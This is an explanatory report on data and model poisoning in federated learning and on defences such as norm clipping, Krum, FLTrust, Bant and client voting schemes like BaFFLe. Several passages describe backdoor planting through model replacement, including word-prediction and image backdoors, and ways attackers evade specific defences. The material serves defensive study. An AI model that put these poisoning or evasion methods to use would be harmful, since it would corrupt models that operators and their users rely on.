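# Voting among clients as a defence against poisoning in federated learning

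## How federated learning works and how a client can poison it

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not want to pool. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting change to the model's parameters, called an update. The server then combines the updates. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training a keyboard or photo app, but they may not want to upload it. By 2021, Google used federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for predicting credit risk, according to *Back to the Drawing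 Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021).

Since the server never sees the data, it cannot check that a client trained honestly. Poisoning means sending harmful updates, or training on corrupted data, to damage or steer the shared model. In one family of defences, clients vote on each other's contributions, either directly or through their updates.

### One training round

Training runs in rounds. The server picks some of the clients, often at random, and sends them the current model. Each client trains it for a while on its own examples by gradient descent, which means repeatedly nudging the parameters in the direction that reduces the model's error. The clients send back their updates, the server averages them, and the next round starts from the result. McMahan and colleagues weight each client by how many examples it trained on. With $w_t$ for the parameters at the start of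 round $t$, $\Delta_k$ for client $k$'s update, $n_k$ for its number of examples and $n$ for the total over the clients taking part, the rule is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

They call this federated averaging. Their formula averages whole models instead of updates, but the result is the same. Each client reports its own count $n_k$, and the server cannot check it because it never sees the data, so a client could increase its weight by overstating the count. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) weight all clients equally in *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, and the arithmetic below does the same.

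Suppose ten clients are training a model with a single parameter, now at 2.0. Nine honest clients each send an update of +0.1, and the tenth, an attacker, wants to move the parameter to 5.0. If the attacker sends the change it wants, +3.0, the average update is 0.39 and the parameter only moves to 2.39. If it multiplies its update by ten and sends +30, the average is 3.09 and the parameter moves to 5.09. The extra 0.09 comes from the honest clients, and it shrinks late in training, when their updates are small and largely cancel. A real model has millions of parameters, but the same arithmetic applies to each.

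Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, called this model replacement and showed that it works on real tasks. One attacker, selected in one round, could make the shared model give the attacker's chosen answer on 100% of the inputs it targeted. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, 8 malicious clients were enough to achieve this on 50% of the targeted inputs, while an attacker who only corrupted training data needed 400.

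In the example, multiplication makes the malicious update 300 times the size of an honest one, so a norm limit, which caps an update's length, would shrink it. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) notes the same large norm, but also allows attackers in the same round to split the multiplied update evenly. If a fifth of the clients are malicious, each has to multiply by only five. An attacker can also skip the multiplication and send smaller poisoned updates over many rounds. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) treats this slower attack as more realistic, though when only one client attacks, later rounds of honest training may gradually erase the attack's effect.

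### Uneven data

Malicious updates are hard to tell from honest ones because honest updates usually differ too, as clients hold different data. If examples were assigned to clients at random, each client's error would match, in expectation, the error over all clients' data. McMahan and colleagues define data as uneven, or "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed), when this condition fails. A client's own error can then be an arbitrarily bad guide to the error that training is supposed to reduce.

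They tested an extreme case on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They sorted the images by digit, cut them into 200 blocks of 300, and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so that most clients had only two digits. Consider a client that has nothing but 4s and 9s. Its honest update pushes the model towards answering 4 or 9 to everything. On its own data that is an improvement, and for the other eight digits it is damage, which only the average over many clients repairs. The repair takes time. With ten clients per round and the best training settings, the model needed 18 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when the images were shuffled and 173 when they were sorted. (Uneven data does not always slow training down. On Shakespeare's plays, with one client per speaking role, the uneven version needed 41 rounds and the shuffled one 192, perhaps because a few roles had a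 great many lines to train on.)

For a defence, the spread among honest updates matters more than the speed. When honest updates point in many directions, a poisoned one is harder to tell apart from them, and an unusual honest client can look like an attacker. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, several defences kept average accuracy at roughly 80% or better against directly altered updates when the data were evenly distributed across clients. On uneven data, only one defence reached about 80%, and it gives the server a small clean dataset as a reference. The next best reached around 66%.

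### Secure aggregation

The server may be unable to see individual updates, because an update can reveal the data behind it. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) give a simple example in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. Many word-prediction models have at least one parameter for each word in the vocabulary, and that parameter changes only if the client's user typed the word. The non-zero entries of the update therefore show which words the user typed. Their remedy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic method by which the server learns only the sum of the updates.

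Every pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 1, and that A and B share the mask 10, A and C share 3, and B and C share 5. A sends 4 + 10 + 3 = 17, B sends 7 − 10 + 5 = 2, and C sends 1 − 3 − 5 = −7. The server adds these and gets 12, the same as 4 + 7 + 1. In the real protocol, the numbers wrap around at a fixed limit so that each masked value looks random. When phones drop out mid-round, some masks don't cancel. To handle this, the clients also give each other encrypted shares of their secrets, which the remaining clients can use to help the server remove the leftover masks. The protocol still works if up to a third of the clients fail.

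Secure aggregation hides each update's size, its direction and its link to a sender. In the ten-client example, the server would see only the total, 30.9. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, this makes poisoning easier, since the server can neither notice the abnormal update nor trace it. Later cryptography partly solves this problem. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each client proves that its update is within a permitted size without revealing the update. Malicious clients can still lie, but only within the permitted range. The server can therefore enforce a norm limit. It still cannot run a similarity test, which compares an update's distance or angle with other updates or a trusted reference, or hold a vote on individual updates, because both need more information than a sum and a size check supply.

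### Kinds of poisoning

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning. In data poisoning, the client's training software runs as intended but on corrupted examples. The usual case is label flipping. If the model is learning to recognise the ten digits, for example, the attacker might relabel every 0 as 9, every 1 as 8, and so on. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself and can write any numbers into it.

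Model poisoning is stronger than data poisoning, partly because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, some operations inside a model can produce only certain gradients. The gradient of max(x, y) with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, whatever the data, but a client that edits its update can send 50 instead. Averaging also dilutes the effect of corrupted data, and *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) cites work in which mislabelled examples did little harm in federated training for this reason. Data poisoning is easier, though, because the attacker only has to control what goes into a device and doesn't have to break into its software.

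Attackers also differ in their aims. Some want general damage, which makes the model worse at everything, while others want targeted errors on a few chosen inputs or classes. Others plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen while the model works normally on the rest. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained image classifiers that could mistake cars with a racing stripe for birds, and keyboards that completed certain sentences with the attacker's word. These backdoors work without anyone altering the photo or sentence when the model is in use. Other backdoors need a trigger added to the input, such as a small patch of pixels, or a sticker that makes a self-driving car read a stop sign as a speed limit. Zhang and colleagues find that most attacks with altered updates aim at general damage, while most data poisoning aims at targeted errors or backdoors. They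 also describe hybrid attacks, which train on trigger images and then multiply the update.

A client can also do harm without being hostile to the project. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) mentions selfish clients who partly replace the shared model so that it favours their own data.

According to NIST, general damage to a model usually shows up in ordinary measures such as accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues are less sure, because a provider whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without the attack. A backdoor is harder to notice because accuracy on clean data may not change. A client that tests the poisoned model on its own examples will probably find nothing wrong unless some of them contain the trigger.

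### What the attacker controls and knows

Bagdasaryan and colleagues make assumptions that much of the later work shares. The attacker fully controls one or more clients, including their data, their training procedure and settings, and the updates they send. It can change its behaviour from round to round. It does not control how the server combines updates or how honest clients train.

Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary more. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, distinguish an attacker with no access to the model (black box), one who can inspect some version of it, possibly an old one (grey box), and one who sees the current round's parameters (white box). The server sends the current model to every client it selects, including malicious ones. A malicious client normally cannot see honest clients' data, but it can train on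 clean data of its own to estimate what honest updates look like. In some attacks in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, malicious clients can read the honest updates before sending their own. Researchers also commonly assume that malicious clients collude, and a demanding test assumes that the attacker knows which defence is in use.

The main disagreement is over how many clients an attacker can control. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier studies of attacks meant to do general damage typically simulated 50 to 100 clients, with 20% to 50% of them malicious. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, a quarter of the clients would be 250 million phones. They argue that an attacker could realistically compromise at most 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into each device and keeping access to it. For consortia of up to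 100 banks or hospitals, they expect contracts and professionally maintained software to make model poisoning unlikely.

They conclude from their experiments that federated learning is "highly robust" even with plain averaging, which seems a little generous given their own figures. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, model poisoning by 0.01% of the clients cut accuracy from 83.4% to 73.4%, a large loss for one client in ten thousand. Their case for defences that need little computation is stronger. With these in place, even 1% of malicious clients reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. Zhang and colleagues fairly object that tests with so few attackers leave the effect of larger groups unclear. This matters most in a small consortium, where two or three malicious members are already several per cent of the clients.

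### Voting, and a standing example

In a plain average, one client's influence has no ceiling, because it grows with the numbers the client sends. Voting puts a ceiling on it. Many parties judge a contribution, and each has a bounded say, such as one yes or no, or a score between fixed limits. An attacker who wants to pass a poisoned update then needs many votes, and one very large number no longer helps. The voter may be a client that tests a model on its own data, or an update that acts for the client when the server counts which updates lie close together. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), clients test the averaged model and report their losses, meaning how badly it does on their data. The server uses the reports to adjust the reputations of the clients that trained in the previous round, then picks the clients with the highest reputations to train next. Since nobody inspects a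 single update, the scheme works with secure aggregation. (A loss is an open-ended number, so it is a vote in this sense only if the server limits how far one report can move the result.)

The rest of this report uses an example with 100 equally weighted clients, 20 of them malicious and working together. If all 100 send updates and the server averages them, the 20 can replace the model by multiplying their updates by five. Each round, the server also draws a panel of 10 voters at random from the 100. A panel contains two malicious voters on average, and only about one panel in ten contains none. The number of clients suits a large consortium of organisations. The malicious share is at the low end of what earlier studies simulated, but it is 200 times the 0.1% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic among phones. At 0.1%, only about one 10-voter panel in a hundred would include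 a malicious voter.

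## The alternatives: limits on update size and tests of similarity

A server can limit a client's influence without a vote by scaling down large updates, or by comparing each update with the others or with one it trusts. These rules take little work to run because clients don't have to test each other's updates, so voting is worth the extra work only if it defends better against poisoning.

### Capping the length

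Norm clipping enforces a norm limit by shortening every update that exceeds it. Write $\|\Delta_k\|$ for the length of client $k$'s update (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and $\tau$ for the greatest length allowed. The server averages the clipped updates

$$\bar{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|\Delta_k\|}\right)$$

which keep their direction. In the earlier example with one parameter, a limit of 0.1 turns the attacker's +30 into +0.1. The parameter then moves from 2.0 to 2.1 instead of 5.09.

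The limit still leaves attackers some influence. If $m$ of $n$ clients are malicious and all send updates of the maximum length $\tau$ in the same direction, they add $m\tau/n$ to the average. With ten clients, two attackers and a limit of 1, that is 0.2 per round. If the attackers repeat this for 50 rounds, they push the model by 10, ten times the longest update the server accepts.

If the shift makes the model worse on honest clients' own data, their training pushes the model back. The eight honest clients cancel out the two attackers once each honest client pushes back by 0.25. Their training counteracts a backdoor less, because they usually have no examples that contain the trigger.

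The server also has to choose $\tau$. A low limit shortens honest updates too and slows training, while a high one allows larger malicious updates. Honest updates shrink as the model improves, so a limit that suited the first round may be far too high by the five-hundredth. FLAME, a backdoor defence in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, handles this by clipping updates to the median length in each round. Centred clipping, another rule they tested, limits how far an update may differ from the previous round's combined update, with the aim of catching attackers who coordinate small changes over many rounds.

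### Distances to the neighbours: Krum

Clipping ignores direction. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, instead looks for the update that sits closest to its neighbours. The server first assumes a maximum number $f$ of malicious clients. It then gives each update the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$. The update with the lowest score becomes the result of the whole round, and the server discards the rest. (Other schemes turn such distances into vote counts.) A wildly inflated update has no chance, since most of its neighbours are far away.

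An attacker can still do well against Krum by sending updates that lie among the honest ones. For example, suppose eight honest clients send values for a single parameter, evenly spaced from 0.0 to 1.4 in steps of 0.2, with a mean of 0.7. Two attackers both send 0.4. With $n = 10$ and $f = 2$, Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its six nearest neighbours, and returns the update with the lowest score. An update at 0.4 scores 0.40 because it has two exact copies, and the next best, at 0.6, scores 0.48. Krum therefore returns 0.4, which is 0.3 from the honest mean, while a plain average would have returned 0.64, which is only 0.06 away.

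Picking one update also wastes the others. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared defences on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos in ten classes, using 1,000 clients with uneven data. Accuracy was 86.6% with plain averaging and only 46.9% with Krum. Norm clipping did not lower accuracy, and Multi-Krum, which averages several low-scoring updates, reached 86.2%. Both versions of Krum measure the distance between every pair of updates, or 4,950 distances for 100 clients.

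Krum judges each client's update by comparing it with the other clients' updates, so it needs an honest majority. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that a malicious majority can define what the server treats as normal behaviour.

### Angles to a trusted update: FLTrust

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, take the standard from the server instead. The server collects a small clean dataset, by default 100 examples, and trains on it in every round as a client would. This produces a reference update $\Delta_0$. Each client's weight is the cosine of the angle between its update and the reference, or zero if the cosine is negative:

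$$T_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\bigr)$$

The server then stretches or shrinks every update to the length of the reference and takes the weighted average:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j} \sum_i T_i \, \frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|} \, \Delta_i$$

An update at 60 degrees to the reference has a cosine of 0.5, so it gets half the weight of a perfectly aligned one. If its length is 1, its component along the reference is 0.5 and its component at right angles to the reference is 0.87. In a model with millions of parameters, the attacker can choose from millions of directions for that second component.

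How much this matters depends on how closely the honest updates align with the reference. In an example with ten clients and a reference of length 1, two attackers send updates at 60 degrees to the reference, both leaning the same way. If the eight honest updates align perfectly with the reference, the weights add up to 9 and the attackers push the result sideways by 0.87/9, or about 0.10, which is half of what clipping allowed them. If the data are uneven and the honest updates have cosines of only 0.2, the weights add up to 2.6 and the attackers hold 38% of the total. The sideways push is then 0.33, even if the honest clients' own sideways parts cancel.

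FLTrust does keep some firm limits. The combined update is never longer than the reference and never points against it. Cao and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for any number of malicious clients. With $g_0$ for the server's gradient, $g$ for the combined one and $\nabla F$ for the true gradient over all data,

$$\|g - \nabla F\| \le 3\,\|g_0 - \nabla F\| + 2\,\|\nabla F\|$$

The first term comes from the server's small sample, and the second fades as the model approaches its optimum. From this they derive a limit on how far the final model can be from the best one, and this limit tightens as the server's dataset grows. But the proof assumes a strongly convex error function, which has a single bowl-shaped minimum, and neural networks don't have one. It also assumes that the server's data and every client's data come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover data that is uneven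 across clients.

The experiments do use uneven data, and most have 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, as in the standing example. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust's error rate was 18% without an attack and at most 20% under any of five attacks, including one that Cao and colleagues designed to exploit FLTrust's formula. The error rate of plain averaging rose from 16% to as much as 90%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Under the attack designed against FLTrust, its accuracy held with 40% malicious clients on all six datasets and with 60% on three of them.

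The rescaling matters as well as the angles. When Cao and colleagues removed it, one attack that multiplied its updates raised the error on handwritten digits from 5% to 94%. The clients still contribute a lot, since a model trained only on the server's 100 digits had an error rate of 21%.

FLTrust depends on the server having a representative dataset. When 60% of the server's CIFAR-10 examples came from a single class, the tailored attack raised the error to 68%, and at 80% every attack on overall accuracy left the model guessing at random. FLTrust is a poor choice if the server can't collect a few hundred representative examples.

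### The three rules compared

Zhang and colleagues tested all three rules against the same attacks, with 24 of 50 clients malicious in one training setting and 4 of 20 in the other. The averages below cover both settings and both even and uneven data. The accuracy columns cover eight attacks that use altered updates. The attack success columns, where lower numbers are better, cover seven attacks that aim at targeted errors or backdoors.

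| Rule | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Norm clipping | 77.9% | 65.4% | 75.6% | 54.5% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |

Norm clipping helps against general damage but hardly at all against targeted attacks. Krum does worse than plain averaging on the digits, perhaps partly because its guarantee requires $2f + 2 < n$, and the test narrowly exceeds that limit with $f = 24$ malicious clients out of $n = 50$.

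FLTrust has the highest accuracy of the tested defences, but on CIFAR-10 the model still gives the attacker's chosen answer for nearly half of the inputs used in targeted attacks. Cao and colleagues had reported a success rate of at most 3% for the one backdoor attack they tried. The server's clean examples contain no triggers, so a backdoored update that also improves the model on ordinary photos can probably point in roughly the same direction as the server's own update and receive a high weight.

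Norm clipping also works with secure aggregation. Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) note in *PRoVEFL* that private systems often use only such simple checks for this reason, and they offer a way to run Krum and FLTrust too. Clients encrypt their updates and split them among two or more servers. The servers compute the scores on encrypted values multiplied by a common secret factor, then decrypt only these scaled scores. The scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so the servers can still find the lowest one. Updates stay private as long as one server is honest.

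### Bant: a trial on the server's data

FLTrust compares directions. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, measure results instead. (A version appeared at AAAI, an AI conference, in March 2026 under the title *Bant* (2026).) Their server keeps a small trial dataset and computes how much each update, applied alone, would lower the model's loss on it. With $\hat{L}$ for the trial loss and $w_t$ for the current model, client $i$'s improvement is

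$$\theta_i = \hat{L}(w_t) - \hat{L}(w_t + \Delta_i)$$

Negative improvements count as zero, written $[\theta_i]_+$. The client's weight $\omega_i$ then blends its old weight with its share of the round's total improvement:

$$\omega_i^{t} = (1-\beta)\,\omega_i^{t-1} + \beta\,\frac{[\theta_i]_+}{\sum_j [\theta_j]_+}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, a client with weight 0.10 that supplies a fifth of the improvement rises to 0.15. If its next update raises the trial loss, its weight halves to 0.075 and the server leaves that update out. Carrying over part of the old weight protects an honest client that has one bad round. It also lets an attacker build up weight by behaving well, though the attacker can only use that weight on updates that lower the trial loss.

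Bant does not need an honest majority because it does not count clients' votes. It needs one reliably honest participant, and the server, with its trial data, can fill that role. The other main assumption is that honest clients' data resemble the server's closely enough. The proven error bound includes a term for the difference, which remains however long training runs. The bound for Bant also requires a convex loss. A variant called AutoBant drops this requirement by choosing, in each round, the mix of updates that minimises the trial loss.

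In the CIFAR-10 tests, ten clients trained a model and the server held 500 trial images. Without an attack, Bant reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for undefended training. When 60% of the clients sent their updates with the signs reversed, Bant reached 84.6%, while undefended training fell to 10%. Bant's worst result was 72.5%, when 70% of the clients sent a reversed, half-size copy of the honest average.

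Molodtsov and colleagues also trained a detector of heart abnormalities on recordings from five hospitals, and used 100 recordings from a public dataset for the trial. For atrial fibrillation, Bant's F1 score (which penalises missed cases and false alarms, and is at best 1) was 0.83 without an attack and 0.68 when four of the five hospitals were malicious. Without a defence, the same attack reduced the score to 0.04.

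I would trust these figures more than the comparison with FLTrust, which fell to 10% accuracy under four of the CIFAR-10 attacks.

Zhang and colleagues found FLTrust the most accurate of 17 defences on the same dataset. Molodtsov and colleagues attribute its poor performance in their tests to its reliance on an honest majority, but FLTrust's formula doesn't require one, so the cause may be their training setup. Their five attacks also all aim to damage the model generally rather than plant a backdoor. A backdoored update that lowers the loss on clean trial data would pass Bant's test and be given weight.

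### Peer-relative screening

A client that has only 4s and 9s may honestly send an update that makes the model worse on the server's test images. A rule that rejects every such update would exclude many honest clients. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, therefore grade each update against the others in its round. The server applies each update alone and records the change in accuracy $g_i$ on 1,000 held-out images. It then computes

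$$z_i = \frac{g_i - m}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{MAD}}$$

where $m$ is the median change and MAD is the median distance from $m$. (The constant makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the changes follow a normal distribution.) The server rejects an update if $z_i$ is below −3.5. Suppose the median update costs 2 percentage points of accuracy and the MAD is 1 point. An update that costs 6 points scores −2.7 and stays, while one that costs 8 points scores −4.0 and goes.

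Each update must also pass a similarity test:

$$D_i = \frac{1 + c_i}{2}\, e^{-\max(0,\; r_i - 1.5)} \ge 0.55$$

Here $c_i$ is the cosine between the update and the median of the round's updates, taken parameter by parameter, and $r_i$ is the update's length divided by the median length. This is a loose limit. An update up to 1.5 times the median length passes at any angle up to about 84 degrees from the median update, and a perfectly aligned one passes at up to 2.1 times the median length. The server weights the accepted updates by a trust score built from current and past behaviour. For each parameter, it also drops the top and bottom 10% of values, but it rounds the number dropped down, so with ten clients per round it trims nothing once it has rejected one update.

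Shrestha and Joshi tested the scheme on handwritten digits with 50 clients, ten of whom relabelled every digit as the next one up. With moderately uneven data, the scheme rejected 95.8% of malicious updates, kept 90.3% of honest ones and reached 98.4% accuracy. Plain averaging reached 72.8%, and its accuracy varied widely between runs. With very uneven data, the scheme rejected 88.6% of malicious updates but kept only 76.9% of honest ones, and accuracy was 95.3%.

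Trust weighting without screening did slightly better there, at 96.4%, although it accepted every malicious update. The weights had already made those updates nearly harmless, so the main effect of adding screening was to lose honest contributions. Screening could still be useful if senders are paid for accepted updates.

The scheme depends on the median client being honest. If the server draws ten of the 50 clients at random, at least half of those ten will be malicious in about 2% of rounds. Shrestha and Joshi tested only this label-flipping attack and didn't vary their thresholds, so it is unclear how well the scheme would work against attackers who design their updates to fall just within the thresholds.

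### When few clients are malicious

Under a norm limit of $\tau$, attackers can shift the combined update by at most their share of the clients times $\tau$ per round, on average. If they control 20% of the clients, that is $0.2\tau$. If they control 0.01%, it is $0.0001\tau$, which adds up to a tenth of one full-length update over a thousand rounds. When attackers are that rare, a more elaborate defence can prevent little additional harm.

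In experiments presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm clipping protected large deployments as well as rules that need more computation. Limiting the number of examples each client may contribute was also highly effective against data poisoning. Some defence is still worth having, because plain averaging lost accuracy when only 0.01% of clients were malicious.

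Later work partly supports them. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) argues that earlier attacks remained effective only when 20% to 50% of clients were malicious, and that studies overstated the threat by assuming a fixed number of attackers in every round. If 0.1% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 100 clients at random each round, about nine rounds in ten contain no attacker.

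Other researchers still assume far larger shares of malicious clients. *OptiGradTrust* (2025) describes a threat model with up to 30% as realistic. *XFED* (2026) varies the share from 1% to 30%, including a simulation with 10,000 clients of whom 100 train in each round, and finds that the damage grows with the share until the model is "nearly unusable". This shows the danger of large groups of attackers but doesn't contradict the case for simple limits when attackers are rare.

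Backdoors are a more serious gap in the argument, because Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only general damage. Under plain averaging, the word-prediction backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only 0.01% of clients to be malicious. A norm limit would have weakened these clients' multiplied updates. Zhang and colleagues got poor results for clipping against backdoors, but at least a fifth of their clients were malicious, so their results don't show how well clipping works when far fewer are.

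In a consortium of 100 clients, a norm limit of $\tau$ lets a single malicious member shift the average update by at most $0.01\tau$ per round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found little damage when 1% of clients were malicious. Twenty colluding members can shift the average twenty times as far, and a norm limit alone is a weak defence against them.

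## Asking clients to test models and vote

FLTrust and Bant check updates against real examples, which the server has to collect. The clients together hold far more data than any server's sample contains, and an attacker cannot see most of it. The server can use this data without collecting it by sending a model to some of the clients. Each client tests the model on its own examples and votes on whether it looks poisoned.

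### What the voters test

Voters can test each update separately, the averages of small groups of updates, or the average of all updates. In the running example, 20 of the 100 clients are malicious. Suppose that all 20 attack and the voters always judge correctly.

- If they test the average of all 100 updates, they reject it, and the server loses the work of all 80 honest clients. It also doesn't learn who attacked, so the same thing can happen in the next round.
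- If they test random groups of five, only about a third of the groups contain no attacker. Rejecting the others costs about 48 of the 80 honest updates.
- If they test each update, the server drops 20 updates and keeps 80.

Testing each update gives the most precise result, but it requires the most work and exposes every client's update to the other clients. In *FIDELIS* (2025), every client tests every update, and an update needs more than half of the votes to be accepted. Testing only the full average requires less work and is compatible with secure aggregation.

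### BaFFLe: voting on the averaged model

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses the less demanding method. After averaging the round's updates, the server picks a panel of ten clients at random and sends them the new model and the most recently accepted ones. A history length of 20 requires 21 old models, which give 20 steps from one model to the next.

Each voter runs all these models on its own labelled examples $D$ and works out two error rates for every class $y$. The first, $\mathrm{err}_D(f)^{y\to *}$, is the share of the examples that belong to class $y$ and that model $f$ gets wrong. The second, $\mathrm{err}_D(f)^{*\to y}$, is the share that $f$ wrongly assigns to $y$. For a step from model $f$ to model $f'$, the voter records the changes

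$$v^s_y = \mathrm{err}_D(f)^{y\to *} - \mathrm{err}_D(f')^{y\to *}, \qquad v^t_y = \mathrm{err}_D(f)^{*\to y} - \mathrm{err}_D(f')^{*\to y}$$

With ten classes, every step becomes a point with 20 coordinates. Suppose a voter has 500 photos. The old model misclassified 5 of those that show cars, and the new one misclassifies 20. The coordinate for misclassified cars is then 5/500 − 20/500 = −0.03. If that coordinate stayed within ±0.004 in all earlier steps, the new step stands out. The method relies on the fact that planting a backdoor often disturbs the model's answers on ordinary examples of one or two classes, so the voter doesn't need a photo that triggers the backdoor.

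The voter computes the new step's local outlier factor to decide whether it stands out. This factor compares the step's distance from its nearest neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours, so a value well above 1 means the step is isolated. The voter rejects the model if the new step's factor exceeds the average factor of the last few accepted steps. If enough voters reject the model (five of the ten, in most of the tests), the server discards it and starts the next round from the last accepted one.

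### How BaFFLe performed

Andreina and colleagues tested the scheme on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on FEMNIST with 3,550, using moderately uneven data. One malicious client used model replacement. On CIFAR-10 it planted a backdoor that made the model classify cars in front of a striped background as birds, and on FEMNIST it made the model mislabel an entire class. No voter had examples of the backdoor. The table shows the results for client votes alone and, for comparison, for a server testing on its own data. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between clients and server.

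| History length | Clean CIFAR-10 models rejected, clients | Clean CIFAR-10 models rejected, server alone | CIFAR-10 attacks missed, clients | FEMNIST attacks missed, clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7–2.1% | 16–19% | 0–10% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.1–2.9% | 11–19% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 0–2.1% | 2–17% | 20–60% | 0–10% |

With a history length of 20, the clients made far fewer false rejections than the server. Some of that advantage may come simply from combining ten votes. If each of ten voters independently rejected 11% to 19% of clean models, five or more would reject the same clean model only about 0.3% to 2.7% of the time.

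The defence depends heavily on the history length. At a length of 10, the voters on FEMNIST rejected no models, clean or poisoned. At 30, the voters on CIFAR-10 missed up to 60% of the attacks. Andreina and colleagues chose 20 after seeing these results, and someone deploying the scheme on a new task would need their own attacks to tune the length.

The number of attacks was also small, at most 15 per setting (five runs with three injected updates each). Even if the voters caught all 15, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. The FEMNIST attack was also easy to notice, since mislabelling a whole class directly changes the error rates that the voters measure.

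In a harder test on CIFAR-10, the attacker knew the defence and adjusted its update until the model passed the same check on the attacker's own data. Client votes missed 11% of these attacks in one of the three data splits and none in the other two. The server alone missed 33% in two splits. The clients and server voting together missed none. The miss rates are all multiples of one ninth, so each setting probably had only nine attempts, which would make 11% a single miss. Evading the vote is hard because the attacker can check its update only against its own data, which differ from the voters' data.

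None of the voters lied in these tests. Andreina and colleagues deal with false votes only by calculating how many rejections the server should require. They also didn't test an attacker that poisons the model a little in each round. Such an attack might be harder to catch, because voters judge each new model against a history that includes every model already accepted.

Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) got a much worse result for BaFFLe in *CrowdGuard*, which presents a rival defence. They gave BaFFLe 30 clean rounds to build a history, then used an attack that keeps the poisoned model close to the shared one. The resulting model gave the attacker's answer on 80% of the backdoor inputs. They argue that a careful attacker can keep predictions on clean data unchanged, so BaFFLe's voters have no change to detect. Their model was less fully trained than the one in the original tests, which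 may explain part of the difference.

Training could have trouble progressing even if BaFFLe's voters voted correctly every time. If the server draws ten of the 100 clients to train in each round, about nine rounds in ten include at least one of the 20 malicious clients. These clients could make the voters reject about 90% of the rounds by attacking whenever they are drawn. The server can't exclude them because the votes don't identify them.

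### Testing groups of updates

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Shielding Collaborative Learning*, have clients test small groups of updates. In their main example of the method's overhead, 50 clients send updates, and the server shuffles these into ten groups of five and averages each group. It sends each group's model to three clients who did not contribute to it. Each tester reports, for each class, whether the model still classifies the tester's own examples correctly. Zhao and colleagues allow only yes or no answers, because a malicious tester could otherwise report an enormous accuracy for a poisoned group.

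Grouping makes model replacement, in which an attacker multiplies its update, easier to notice. An attacker has to multiply its update by 50 for it to survive an average over 50 clients. In a group of five, this is ten times too much, and the group's model fails on ordinary examples. If the attacker multiplies by five instead, the group's model can look normal, but the final average over ten groups shrinks the attack to a tenth of its size. In an experiment where the attacker multiplied its update by ten, the attack kept both the backdoor and normal accuracy only in groups of exactly ten. The final average would weaken the attack less if colluding attackers were spread over many groups.

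The server reduces a group's weight as soon as one tester reports a problem. With $e$ testers, of whom $r \ge 1$ report one, the formula simplifies to

$$c = \max\left(0,\; v - \frac{4v\,(r-1)^2}{(e-2)^2}\right)$$

where $v$ is the weight after a single report. The weight reaches zero when half of the testers report a problem. With three testers and $v = 0.5$, one report halves the group's weight and two remove the group. Zhao and colleagues chose 0.5 by experiment. When one of ten groups carried a backdoor, halving its weight cut the backdoor's success rate to about 15%, while a weight of 0.75 left it working.

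When data are spread unevenly among clients, some may have no pictures of cars, for example, and so can't judge how well a model recognises them. The clients therefore tell the server which classes they have enough examples of (say, more than 100 images), and the server picks testers accordingly. This helps honest clients with unusual data, but it gives the server some information about each client's data, and a malicious client can lie about its classes to get picked.

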